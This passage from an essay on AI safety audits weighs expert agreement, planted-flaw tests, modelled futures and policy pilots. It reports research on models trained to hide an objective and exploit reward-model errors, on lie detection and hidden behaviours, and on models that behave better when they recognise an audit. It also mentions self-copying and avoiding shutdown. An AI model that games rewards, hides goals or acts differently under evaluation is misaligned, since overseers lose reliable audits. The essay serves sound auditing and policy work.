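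For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were both to train the model to give the answer it would give without pressure. They differed mainly in the details of the training examples. The humans had apparently found the right general approach, but the score depended on the specific version.

The study also contains a small parallel to CAST. When Chen and colleagues let AI agents optimise a single benchmark for resistance to hidden instructions in a text, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. It achieved only 2% and −12% on two other benchmarks for the same weakness, so it had improved the score on one test without making the model much safer. Using several benchmarks reduced this problem, but even several benchmarks are a substitute for measuring how a model behaves in real use.

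In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how far AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are good. They had an AI model write 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

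Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for choices that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion. For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher with that level of confidence had scored the proposals at least two points apart. In those pairs, other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

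The 77% therefore measures agreement only on pairs chosen for having a clear favourite. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the preferred one may not have produced better research. The 53% is more relevant to surveys of endorsement. People from the same small field would probably nearly all agree that companies should fund good safety research, but they could hardly agree on which of two proposals was better. When they discussed their disagreements, 23% turned out to come from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability, and 17% from somebody misreading the proposal. These percentages are rough because the study had only ten researchers and used proposals from a single AI model.

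*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgement by results. It asked 24 human experts and 20 AI models to design a series of experiments on AI development problems, with the same computing budget. The best model reached the best human's results with less than half the computing time. But the human experts could see how each experiment turned out before planning the next, which people who endorse a policy in a survey cannot do.

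None of these three studies asked anyone to judge a policy. Judging whether a measure would do any good may be easier than inventing a training method that improves several benchmarks at once, so the poor scores of the human ideas could make experts look worse than they are. But policy is harder in other ways. A training method for a small model can be scored within about an hour, whereas an audit requirement takes effect over years. Researchers can learn from their mistakes about training methods by running another experiment, but they have had almost no chance to do that with audits.

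## What evidence would support a claim of robustness?

Evidence of robustness has to concern one particular measure. Experts A, B and C all endorsed audits, but at least one of them gave each of the three versions a minus sign. Suppose somebody designs a fourth version to meet their objections. In it, evaluators with security clearance work inside the company, where they can use unreleased models, read internal records and talk to any employee. They write their own report, and a party with no stake in the company decides which passages to remove before publication.

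A gives this version +1, because vetted people are less likely to leak secrets and the neutral party should keep dangerous details out of print. B gives it +2, a point less than free publication, because some important passages may disappear. C gives it +1, the same as the other two versions without a licence. If these numbers are right, version 4 is better than no audit under all three worldviews. But so far they are three people's guesses. At least six kinds of evidence could help to check them.

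### A description that two readers would carry out alike

Expert agreement supports a claim of robustness only if the experts all judged the same version of the intervention and companies then adopt that version. A precise description helps with both. A researcher could test a description's precision by giving it to two teams that may not confer and asking each to plan an audit of the same company. Each team would list the files it would request, the staff it would interview, and the findings it would publish from a sample of 20. If one team would withhold four findings and the other thirteen, the description needs another draft, because people who endorse it could be picturing very different audits.

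A bad audit can have a precise description too, and companies can exploit whatever the description leaves out. New York's law on hiring software gave auditors an exact formula but let employers decide whether the law covered them. A rule that names today's tests may also force auditors to keep using them long after every model can pass. It would be safer for the rule to specify who chooses the tests and how often they must review their choices.

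### Paying people to look for harm

The last premise of the inference is that somebody has considered how the measure could backfire. An organised search would support this premise, provided that the searchers are rewarded for finding ways it could. Software companies already pay strangers who report security flaws. A legislature could similarly pay for each plausible account of how version 4 would leave people worse off. The judging panel should include both supporters and opponents of audits.

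Armed forces sometimes appoint a red team to argue against a planned operation. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan, aimed at a supposed suicide bomber, killed ten civilians, including children. According to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, the Defense Department's review concluded that a red team might have prevented the strike. The review made that judgement in hindsight, and nobody knows how often red teams miss fatal mistakes.

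A search that finds nothing proves little if the searchers were bad at searching. Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 ways for the audit to backfire, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so perhaps it finds about half of everything there is to find. That would make the total

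(12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two lists contain 16 different items, which leaves about four undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes the two teams find problems independently. If both teams come from the same field, they will tend to find the same obvious problems, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. It would help to recruit one team from people who know little about AI but a lot about how companies respond to inspectors.

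### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Endorsements from opposed camps would be stronger evidence than the same number from people who share assumptions, provided that everyone endorsed the same written version of the intervention. They would be stronger still if each camp had tried hard to change the other's mind. One way to organise this is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement and agree on what evidence would change their views.

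The most ambitious attempt on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

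The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted both human extinction and a collapse without recovery as existential catastrophes. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

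One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The project was more successful at explaining the disagreement. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were only ten points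 apart, at 30% and 40%. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and thought demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more.

Nobody in the project had to judge an intervention, and agreeing on one might be easier. A participant in the sceptical group thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks this way can support an audit without first settling how large the risk is. But A and B disagree about what audits do, so they would need cruxes about leaks and suppressed findings.

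Adversarial collaborations often fail to produce agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Opponents can also agree on a test that doesn't address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes out of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories, warns that requiring every theory to make a prediction can lead to tests of side issues. A and B might agree to test whether evaluators can find a fault in a small model, even though they disagree about whether the public would hear about it.

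### Planted flaws

Experts who endorse audits usually assume that auditors can find what a company has missed or hidden. Researchers can test that assumption by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that this system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

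Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used several methods, including searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model, and it did not find the objective.

This fits what Goyal and colleagues found about access, but four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A useful follow-up would give some teams only the data and others only the weights.

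Later projects make such experiments easier to repeat. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours that they seldom disclose when asked. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which an AI auditor looked for planted flaws in medical models. An auditor could cheat by detecting signs that a flaw had been planted, rather than the flaw itself, so the researchers checked beforehand, for all 32 models, that a flawed model answered in the same form as its clean counterpart. They also read every piece of code in which the auditor tried to look inside the model or the testing tool. Clean models are also useful for measuring false alarms, since an auditor that declared every model flawed would find all the planted flaws.

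An auditor who does well on planted flaws may not do as well on natural ones, because the auditor may be good mainly at finding the kinds of flaw that researchers plant. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on models instructed to lie. Given one lie and one honest reply, a detector with the most data and access identified the lie 99% of the time. On kinds of lie it had not trained on, it was right only 67% of the time, and on one kind it did no better than chance.

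### Audited and unaudited releases

The most direct way to find out whether audits do good is to compare audited companies or models with unaudited ones. A test of version 4 would need an unaudited group, which the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits lacked.

Only six companies signed the White House Accord, too few for a trial that randomises audits between companies. If a researcher picked three at random to be audited, there would be 20 possible ways to choose them, so all three audited companies would do better than the other three one time in 20 even if audits had no effect. Randomising within companies would be better. Suppose a company sends a random 100 of its next 200 minor model updates to the evaluators, and serious faults turn up after release in 10% of the audited updates and 20% of the others. That difference is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence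 that the audits helped.

Results like these would reduce the need to rely on experts' ability to predict effects, but they have problems too. Staff who learn from an audit may also improve the unaudited updates, which would make audits look less useful than they are. Companies will presumably refuse to leave their most dangerous models unaudited for an experiment, so the evidence would come from safer ones. Disasters are also too rare to compare directly. If each company would have one every hundred years on average, six companies would have an average of 0.3 between them in five years. Researchers would have to count faults instead and hope that fewer faults mean fewer disasters. Cardiologists once made a similar assumption about extra heartbeats, but some drugs that reduced them turned out to increase deaths.

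### Many modelled futures

Experiments can only show how an audit works in conditions that already exist. To explore other conditions, analysts can use robust decision making, a method for choosing policies when nobody can agree on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replaced the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve our long-term interests. The method does not start from a best-estimate future, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain. Its steps are roughly these:

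1. List the policy options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
2. Run each option through the model under a great many combinations of assumptions.
3. Look for what the combinations in which an option fails have in common.
4. Change the option to deal with those failures, and run it again.
5. Compare the options that remain, including what each would sacrifice to avoid its worst failures.

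A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for audits. If a dangerous model would do one unit of harm without an audit, the earlier formula for false assurance (with *d* for the share of dangerous models caught and *r* for the extra harm when people relax) makes the benefit 1 − (1 − d)(1 + r), before counting leaks:

| Share caught (*d*) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
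| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Now suppose that leaks of secret information do 0, 0.1 or 0.3 units of harm, which makes 27 combinations. The audit is better than nothing in 16 of them, worse in ten and equal in one. In all ten cases where it is worse, auditors catch half of the dangerous models or fewer, and in most of them people also relax.

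The analyst can therefore require that somebody test the auditors with planted flaws every year and publish their score, and that nobody drop a precaution because of a clean report from auditors who score below 80%. If this works perfectly, *r* falls to 0 whenever *d* is 0.2 or 0.5, and the audit is better than nothing in 24 of the 27 combinations. It fails in the other three because poor auditors leak a lot. If security clearance also keeps the harm from leaks below 0.2, the audit is better than nothing in all 27.

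*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies with built-in adjustment. Its example for climate change is a safety valve that ensures emissions fall without costs rising too far.

The 24 out of 27 is not a probability, since nobody has said how likely each combination is. All 27 results also come from the same equation, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. If the equation leaves out an effect, such as evaluators taking the company's best engineers away from security work, the results won't reveal it.

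### When does agreement between models count?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when agreement between imperfect models is evidence. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins noted that every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so it is hard to know whether a result depends on them. He proposed studying the same problem with several models whose simplifications are independent of each other. If the models agree, he argued, the result is less likely to depend on the simplifications in any one of them.

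Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the number of prey *V* and the number of predators *P* change at the rates

dV/dt = gV − cVP
dP/dt = ecVP − mP,

where *g* is how fast prey multiply, *c* how readily predators catch them, *e* how efficiently predators turn prey into offspring, and *m* how fast predators die. Setting both rates to zero gives the average numbers, P = g/c and V = m/(ec), so the ratio of predators to prey is ge/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *g* and raises *m*, which lowers the ratio. Spraying therefore leaves relatively more prey, which may be the pest that the farmer wanted to get rid of.

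The pesticide result still holds when modellers add a limit on the prey population or on how much each predator can eat. The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but a slight change to the model removes that prediction. Someone using Levins's method would therefore trust the pesticide result but not the prediction of endless cycles.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. Models that are all false can agree on a false result, so agreement is no guarantee when nobody knows whether any of them is true. Levins also wanted the models to share a biological assumption, so they were never independent. Weisberg replies that the method identifies a conditional claim, that the result will usually follow if a certain causal structure is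 present, but researchers still have to observe whether that structure is present.

In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt discussed twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all the models implied that group selection seldom matters, but an experiment with flour beetles found that it could overwhelm selection between individuals. Every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all five. Each assumption made group selection look weaker. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their differences of opinion had not protected them from a shared mistake.

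A, B and C could be making such a mistake, because all three assume that a model behaves in an audit much as it does in ordinary use. If models can recognise an audit and behave better during it, all three numbers are too high, and the agreement between three opposed worldviews won't reveal the error.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, offers a better rule for choosing tests: a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests did not rule out. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants in case the cause was peculiar to the first one, and powdered minerals in case it was a living force. Many of his experiments were almost identical, but each differed in the way needed to test a rival explanation. The particles kept moving, and these experiments later helped to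 support the explanation that invisible molecules were pushing them.

A tenth team of evaluators looking for the same planted flaw would add little evidence of robustness. Comparing a model's behaviour during audits with records of its ordinary use would add much more, because it could rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most cases of agreement between models. If several models of an epidemic all imply that a measure will work, their agreement is a fact about the models, and the measure's success in the real world can't explain it unless the models are also reliable. Harris compares some sets of models to a room of people who have all promised to name the same murder suspect, so that questioning a second person adds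 nothing. Lehtinen argues that agreement between models can strengthen a result's indirect links to the data without making the result highly probable. For version 4, this means that modelled futures are useful for finding weaknesses, but tests on real auditors have to provide most of the support.

### Testing the three numbers

Each expert's score for version 4 depends on a belief that researchers could test. The earlier scores indicate how wrong that belief would have to be to change the score's sign.

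A gave +2 to an audit that the company controls and −3 to one with deep access and free publication, so A thinks that exposing the secrets does five points of harm. If the safeguards in version 4 prevent a share *s* of that harm, the value of version 4 to A is 2 − 5(1 − *s*). By rating it +1, A therefore assumes that the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. If they prevent less than 60%, the value is negative.

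B gave a score of −2 when the company controls publication and +3 when the auditor can publish freely. If the neutral party allows publication of a share *p* of the findings that the company would rather hide, the value to B is about −2 + 5p. B's score of +2 therefore implies that 80% of those findings are published, and the value is negative if fewer than 40% are.

C gave +1 to both of those versions and −2 to a state licence. C would worry that security clearance and redaction cause delays and favour large companies just as a licence does. If version 4 goes a fraction *q* of the way towards a licence, its value to C is 1 − 3*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds a third.

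| Expert | Score | Test | Negative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | Put harmless decoy secrets in the files, and pay attackers to recover them from evaluators or published reports. Repeat with uncleared evaluators and no redactions. | The safeguards prevent less than 60% of the harm |
| B | +2 | Plant findings that would embarrass the company without helping an attacker, and count how many reach the public. | Fewer than 40% get through |
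| C | +1 | Assign minor updates at random to version 4 or no audit, and compare delays and costs at large and small companies. | The burden is more than a third of what C expects from a licence |

The straight-line formulas are crude, and converting a count of stolen decoys into a share of harm takes judgement. A, B and C should ideally agree on the conversion before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each will be tempted to explain away a bad result. If all three scores stay positive, the case for version 4 will no longer depend on whether they guessed well. A fourth worldview could still give it a negative score, so the researchers should also look for people who oppose version 4 and test what they predict.

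### Effects nobody has thought of

No list of tests can fully answer DiGiovanni's concern that an intervention could backfire in ways no one has discovered. An intervention's total value is *K* + *U*, where *K* is the value of the effects people have considered and *U* is the value of all the others. Careful testing might show that *K* is about +1. But if the expected value of *U* could reasonably be anywhere between −3 and +3, the expected total could be anywhere between −2 and +4, so the evidence does not show whether it is positive or negative.

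The simplest reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so their expected value is zero and the verdict depends only on *K*. The objector can answer that not knowing *U* is no reason to set it at exactly zero. Someone who thinks complicated plans tend to go wrong might set it at −2, while someone who thinks well-meant work often brings unexpected benefits might set it at +2. If neither has much evidence, the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice.

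Past experience might help to choose between them. Some people who cared about animal welfare encouraged others to eat less beef, and later realised that those who switched to chicken might cause many more animals to suffer, because chickens are so much smaller. Supporters of the objection take such reversals as a sign that more are coming. Critics reply that somebody had usually pointed out the problem early and others had given it too little weight, which is a reason to estimate known risks better. Supporters answer that vaguely knowing that something might go wrong is of little use until somebody works out how. On that view, the estimate of four undiscovered problems from the two search teams covers only the kinds of problem such teams know how to describe.

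Another reply is that the objection would forbid almost everything, even putting out a fire, since wetting a wall might have unknown consequences. This reply is persuasive when the benefit is large, direct and quick, as it is for someone in a burning house, but less so for a measure whose known benefits are small or uncertain, or whose most important effects may come much later. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the benefits of science.

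The objection therefore weakens some claims about version 4 more than others. Over five years, people can watch for leaks, delays and careless behaviour, including kinds they didn't expect, and stop the audits if the harm is too great. Good results would support the claim that the audits make AI companies safer during that period. It is much harder to support the claim that the audits improve the whole long-term future, because that also depends on which companies, governments and AI systems end up with power, and five years of good audits would provide very little evidence about that.

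## Is expert agreement reason enough to act without proof of robustness?

Most of these tests would take years, and governments and companies have to decide about audits sooner. They often adopt measures that could turn out badly, and are often right to. Agreement among experts can be a good reason to try a measure even though it doesn't show that the measure is robustly good. But anyone trying a measure on that basis should decide in advance what would make them stop, and then watch the results.

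### Betting on the likelier worldview

Experts A, B and C scored version 1 of the audit, in which the company picks its auditor and controls publication, at +2, −2 and +1, so it is not robustly good. But having no audit isn't robustly better, since A and C both prefer version 1. A rule that allowed only what is best under every plausible worldview would forbid both introducing version 1 and going without it. It would also forbid both adopting most other policies and going without them, because someone with a defensible worldview usually expects harm from each option.

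Expected value can settle such cases. Suppose a legislator gives B's worldview a probability of *b* and splits the rest equally between A's and C's. The expected value of version 1 is then

2 × (1 − b)/2 + 1 × (1 − b)/2 − 2b = 1.5 − 3.5b,

which is positive if *b* is below about 43%. A legislator who thinks B is probably wrong can reasonably support version 1 while admitting that B may be right.

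Expert agreement can help with such a bet even when the experts share many assumptions. On the earlier rough estimate, 51 experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would raise even odds to nearly four to one. Those are good odds if the benefit and the possible harm are about the same size and the experts had the proposed version in mind, but they aren't good enough if the harm would be five times the benefit. The 2023 survey had no question about the size of the benefit or the harm.

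Being better than doing nothing is also a weak standard. An essay on social programmes in Vital City, a New York policy journal, argues that a programme should spread only if no known alternative, such as giving people cash, has higher net benefits. An audit that does only a little good could fail that test.

### The cost of waiting

Early action against an uncertain risk may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, calls this the evidence dilemma. It finds robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks from future abilities, researchers still rely on models, laboratory studies and theory.

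Better evidence may also arrive too late to use. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that they would give little help to someone building a weapon. Passing those tests doesn't show that the danger is high either, so the company supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

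This is a strong argument against doing nothing until the evidence is complete. But it applies equally to audits, better security and a pause in development, so it can't show that audits are the right response. It supports trying something soon, preferably something that will quickly show whether it works.

### How much evidence should a policy need?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy, in which evidence of risks would have to meet a high standard before governments made major policy commitments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that such demands have often delayed regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

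Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier for researchers to measure than others. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger made engineers take the warnings before its tenth less seriously. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

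Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels concerns process. The researchers accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to introduce process rules, which help people find out more. They list 15 such measures, including mandatory risk assessments by independent third parties. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required these assessments, and only China, the European Union and South Korea partly required them.

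The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a fuller statement, in which they disclosed their company ties and acknowledged that tobacco firms had exploited uncertainty. They said policymakers should not stay idle while evidence is scarce and should design policies that produce more of it. Both camps now favour outside testing. The main difference is that the 20 researchers would encourage companies to have their models tested before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it.

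Casper and colleagues say that process rules often have no substantial downside. That seems right for their main example, a duty to register large models, where the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. It is less convincing for audits, which can leak secrets or make people careless. Their argument therefore shows that audits are worth trying, and it supports some versions more than others. They want the third party to report its access, methods and findings, whereas Version 1 might produce only a clean certificate, from which people would learn very little.

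*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sides with Casper and colleagues, and treats weak evidence that AI could escape human control as a reason for independent assessments and incident reporting. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects that people who expect human-level AI soon rely on stories and improvised models. Someone who agrees with the post could still support an inexpensive audit to check whether the worry has any basis, but would have less reason to pay for an expensive one.

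*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a related fear, that companies gain control of regulation by flooding officials with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. It concludes that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. But the study counted citations and did not measure influence on the final rules, so companies could still be shaping policy by funding research or meeting officials privately.

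### Agreement as a way to coordinate

Besides being evidence about a measure, expert agreement can change what the measure achieves. Suppose an audit gains a company one unit but delays its next model, which loses it three units if rivals release theirs first. A company that commissions an audit alone loses two units overall. If every company commissions one, nobody falls behind and each gains one unit. A public consensus among experts can give each company some confidence that the others will commission audits too, even if those experts are poor at predicting what audits will do.

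Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, and Anthropic has an interest in taking credit.

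Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of that policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. But he doubts that the race to build powerful AI is a coordination problem, because some companies would treat a rival's slowdown as an opportunity. One such company could turn the gain of one unit back into a loss of two. Coordination also makes it harder to learn whether an audit works, because if every company adopts it at once, there is no unaudited company to compare them with.

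Agreement can also make a rule more legitimate. Companies and the public are more likely to accept a rule that experts from several camps support, so regulators can spend less on enforcing it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has no established process for reaching such agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors discuss their disagreements at length instead of voting, describe uncertainty in standard terms, and publish dissenting comments. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

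Such a consensus report would be a much better guide to policy than a survey, because the participants would have to agree on what they meant, but it would still not show that audits are robustly good. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to work on questions such as which tests of AI models are reliable, and deliberately leaves out whether regulating AI is a good idea. Bommasani also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities. A consensus report on audits could likewise leave out a rare way for them to backfire, even though that risk might matter most.

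NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI industry funding, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Even a fair process among researchers leaves out most of the people the rules would affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes this point about itself, noting that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

### What the label changes

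These arguments show that a measure is worth trying, not that it is robustly good, and the difference can affect how people carry it out. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes institutions trying a measure by acting on the best evidence they have, stating their uncertainties, monitoring the results and revising their controls. People who consider a measure robustly good have little reason to spend resources on any of this.

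A simple model shows how much that could cost. Suppose a measure will be worth either +1 or −1 a year, and nobody knows which. One government runs it for ten years regardless. Another runs it for a year, evaluates it, and continues for nine more years only if the result is favourable. If the measure has a probability *p* of being good and the evaluation is right with probability *q*, the second approach is worth

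(2p − 1) + 9 × [pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)].

| Chance the measure is good | Ten years regardless | Pilot, evaluation always right | Pilot, evaluation right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.0 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| 60% | +2.0 | +5.6 | +3.8 |
| 90% | +8.0 | +8.9 | +7.1 |

A measure that is more likely to be bad than good can still be worth trying, as the first row shows, because the government can stop after a year. At 60%, a government that wrongly considers the measure robustly good loses nearly half the value it could have gained with a fairly accurate evaluation. The model assumes that the harm shows up within the year and ends with the pilot. But people may not notice false assurance from an audit until there is a disaster, and ending the pilot does not undo the theft of a secret, so a pilot audit needs security limits from the start.

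Anthropic's scaling policy is an example of a first attempt that became hard to change. In 2023, Karnofsky called such policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who held different views, but critics more worried about AI objected that they had never accepted the compromise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Karnofsky considered that version a "v1" and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow".

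According to Karnofsky, the policy then began to distort Anthropic's judgement. The next levels seemed to require protection against attacks by states, which the company could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that their models had not reached those levels, though Karnofsky does not think any of their decisions were unreasonable. The revised policy drops the implied promise to pause unilaterally.

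Karnofsky works for the company that benefits from this flexibility, and many people wanted rigid promises because they don't trust companies to revise them for good reasons. The earlier finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them partly supports that distrust. A company that can stop whenever a measure becomes inconvenient isn't really testing it. The exit conditions should be written down before the trial starts, and someone other than the company should decide whether they have been met.

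### A law without a standard and a pilot with an end

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill had passed with broad support and requires annual independent audits of frontier AI models' safety practices. Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law relies on for these audits does not yet exist.

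Passing the law first may still be sensible. Few firms will train AI auditors before they have customers, and a law requiring audits guarantees customers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects the new auditors to work like financial accounting firms. The European Union's AI Act poses a similar problem because nobody has fully turned its abstract requirements into tests. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) treats this uncertainty as a chance for companies, auditors and regulators to negotiate what the rules mean, partly in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision.

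People may trust the audits before anyone knows how accurate they are. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says the law forces the largest companies to prove their systems are safe before release. A yearly audit of safety practices can't prove that, and a clean report could falsely reassure customers who think it does.

By contrast, Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS includes pilots, such as a special track for policy research that would run for a single year. The pilots are meant to require few resources and to show whether the conference should invest more in building consensus or stop. Similarly, a state could pay for one year of audits at a few companies, plant flaws to measure how many the auditors find, and let the programme expire unless they find an agreed share. But companies might wait out the year without hiring or training anyone, whereas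 a permanent law gives them a reason to prepare.

The two approaches can be combined. A legislature could pass a permanent duty to be audited, which would give auditors a reason to enter the business, but make the first standard expire after two years, so that regulators would have to look at the results before renewing it. Under such a law, it would matter little whether supporters called audits robustly good or worth trying.

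### When the label makes no difference

The label also makes no difference when no likely finding would change the decision. In the last row of the table, the measure has a 90% chance of being good and the evaluation is right 80% of the time. After an unfavourable result, the chance that the measure is good is still

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

A sensible government would continue whatever the evaluation found, so it may as well save the money. The pilot in that row did worse than ten uninterrupted years only because it stopped automatically after a bad result.

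People can also sometimes agree on what to do without settling which worldview is right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors of AI systems, when they face several credible readings of the evidence, ask whether each would justify the same action. A, B and C would all close the accounts that day if an auditor found that former employees could still log in to a company's servers. They would do the same whether someone called the measure robustly good or merely worth trying.
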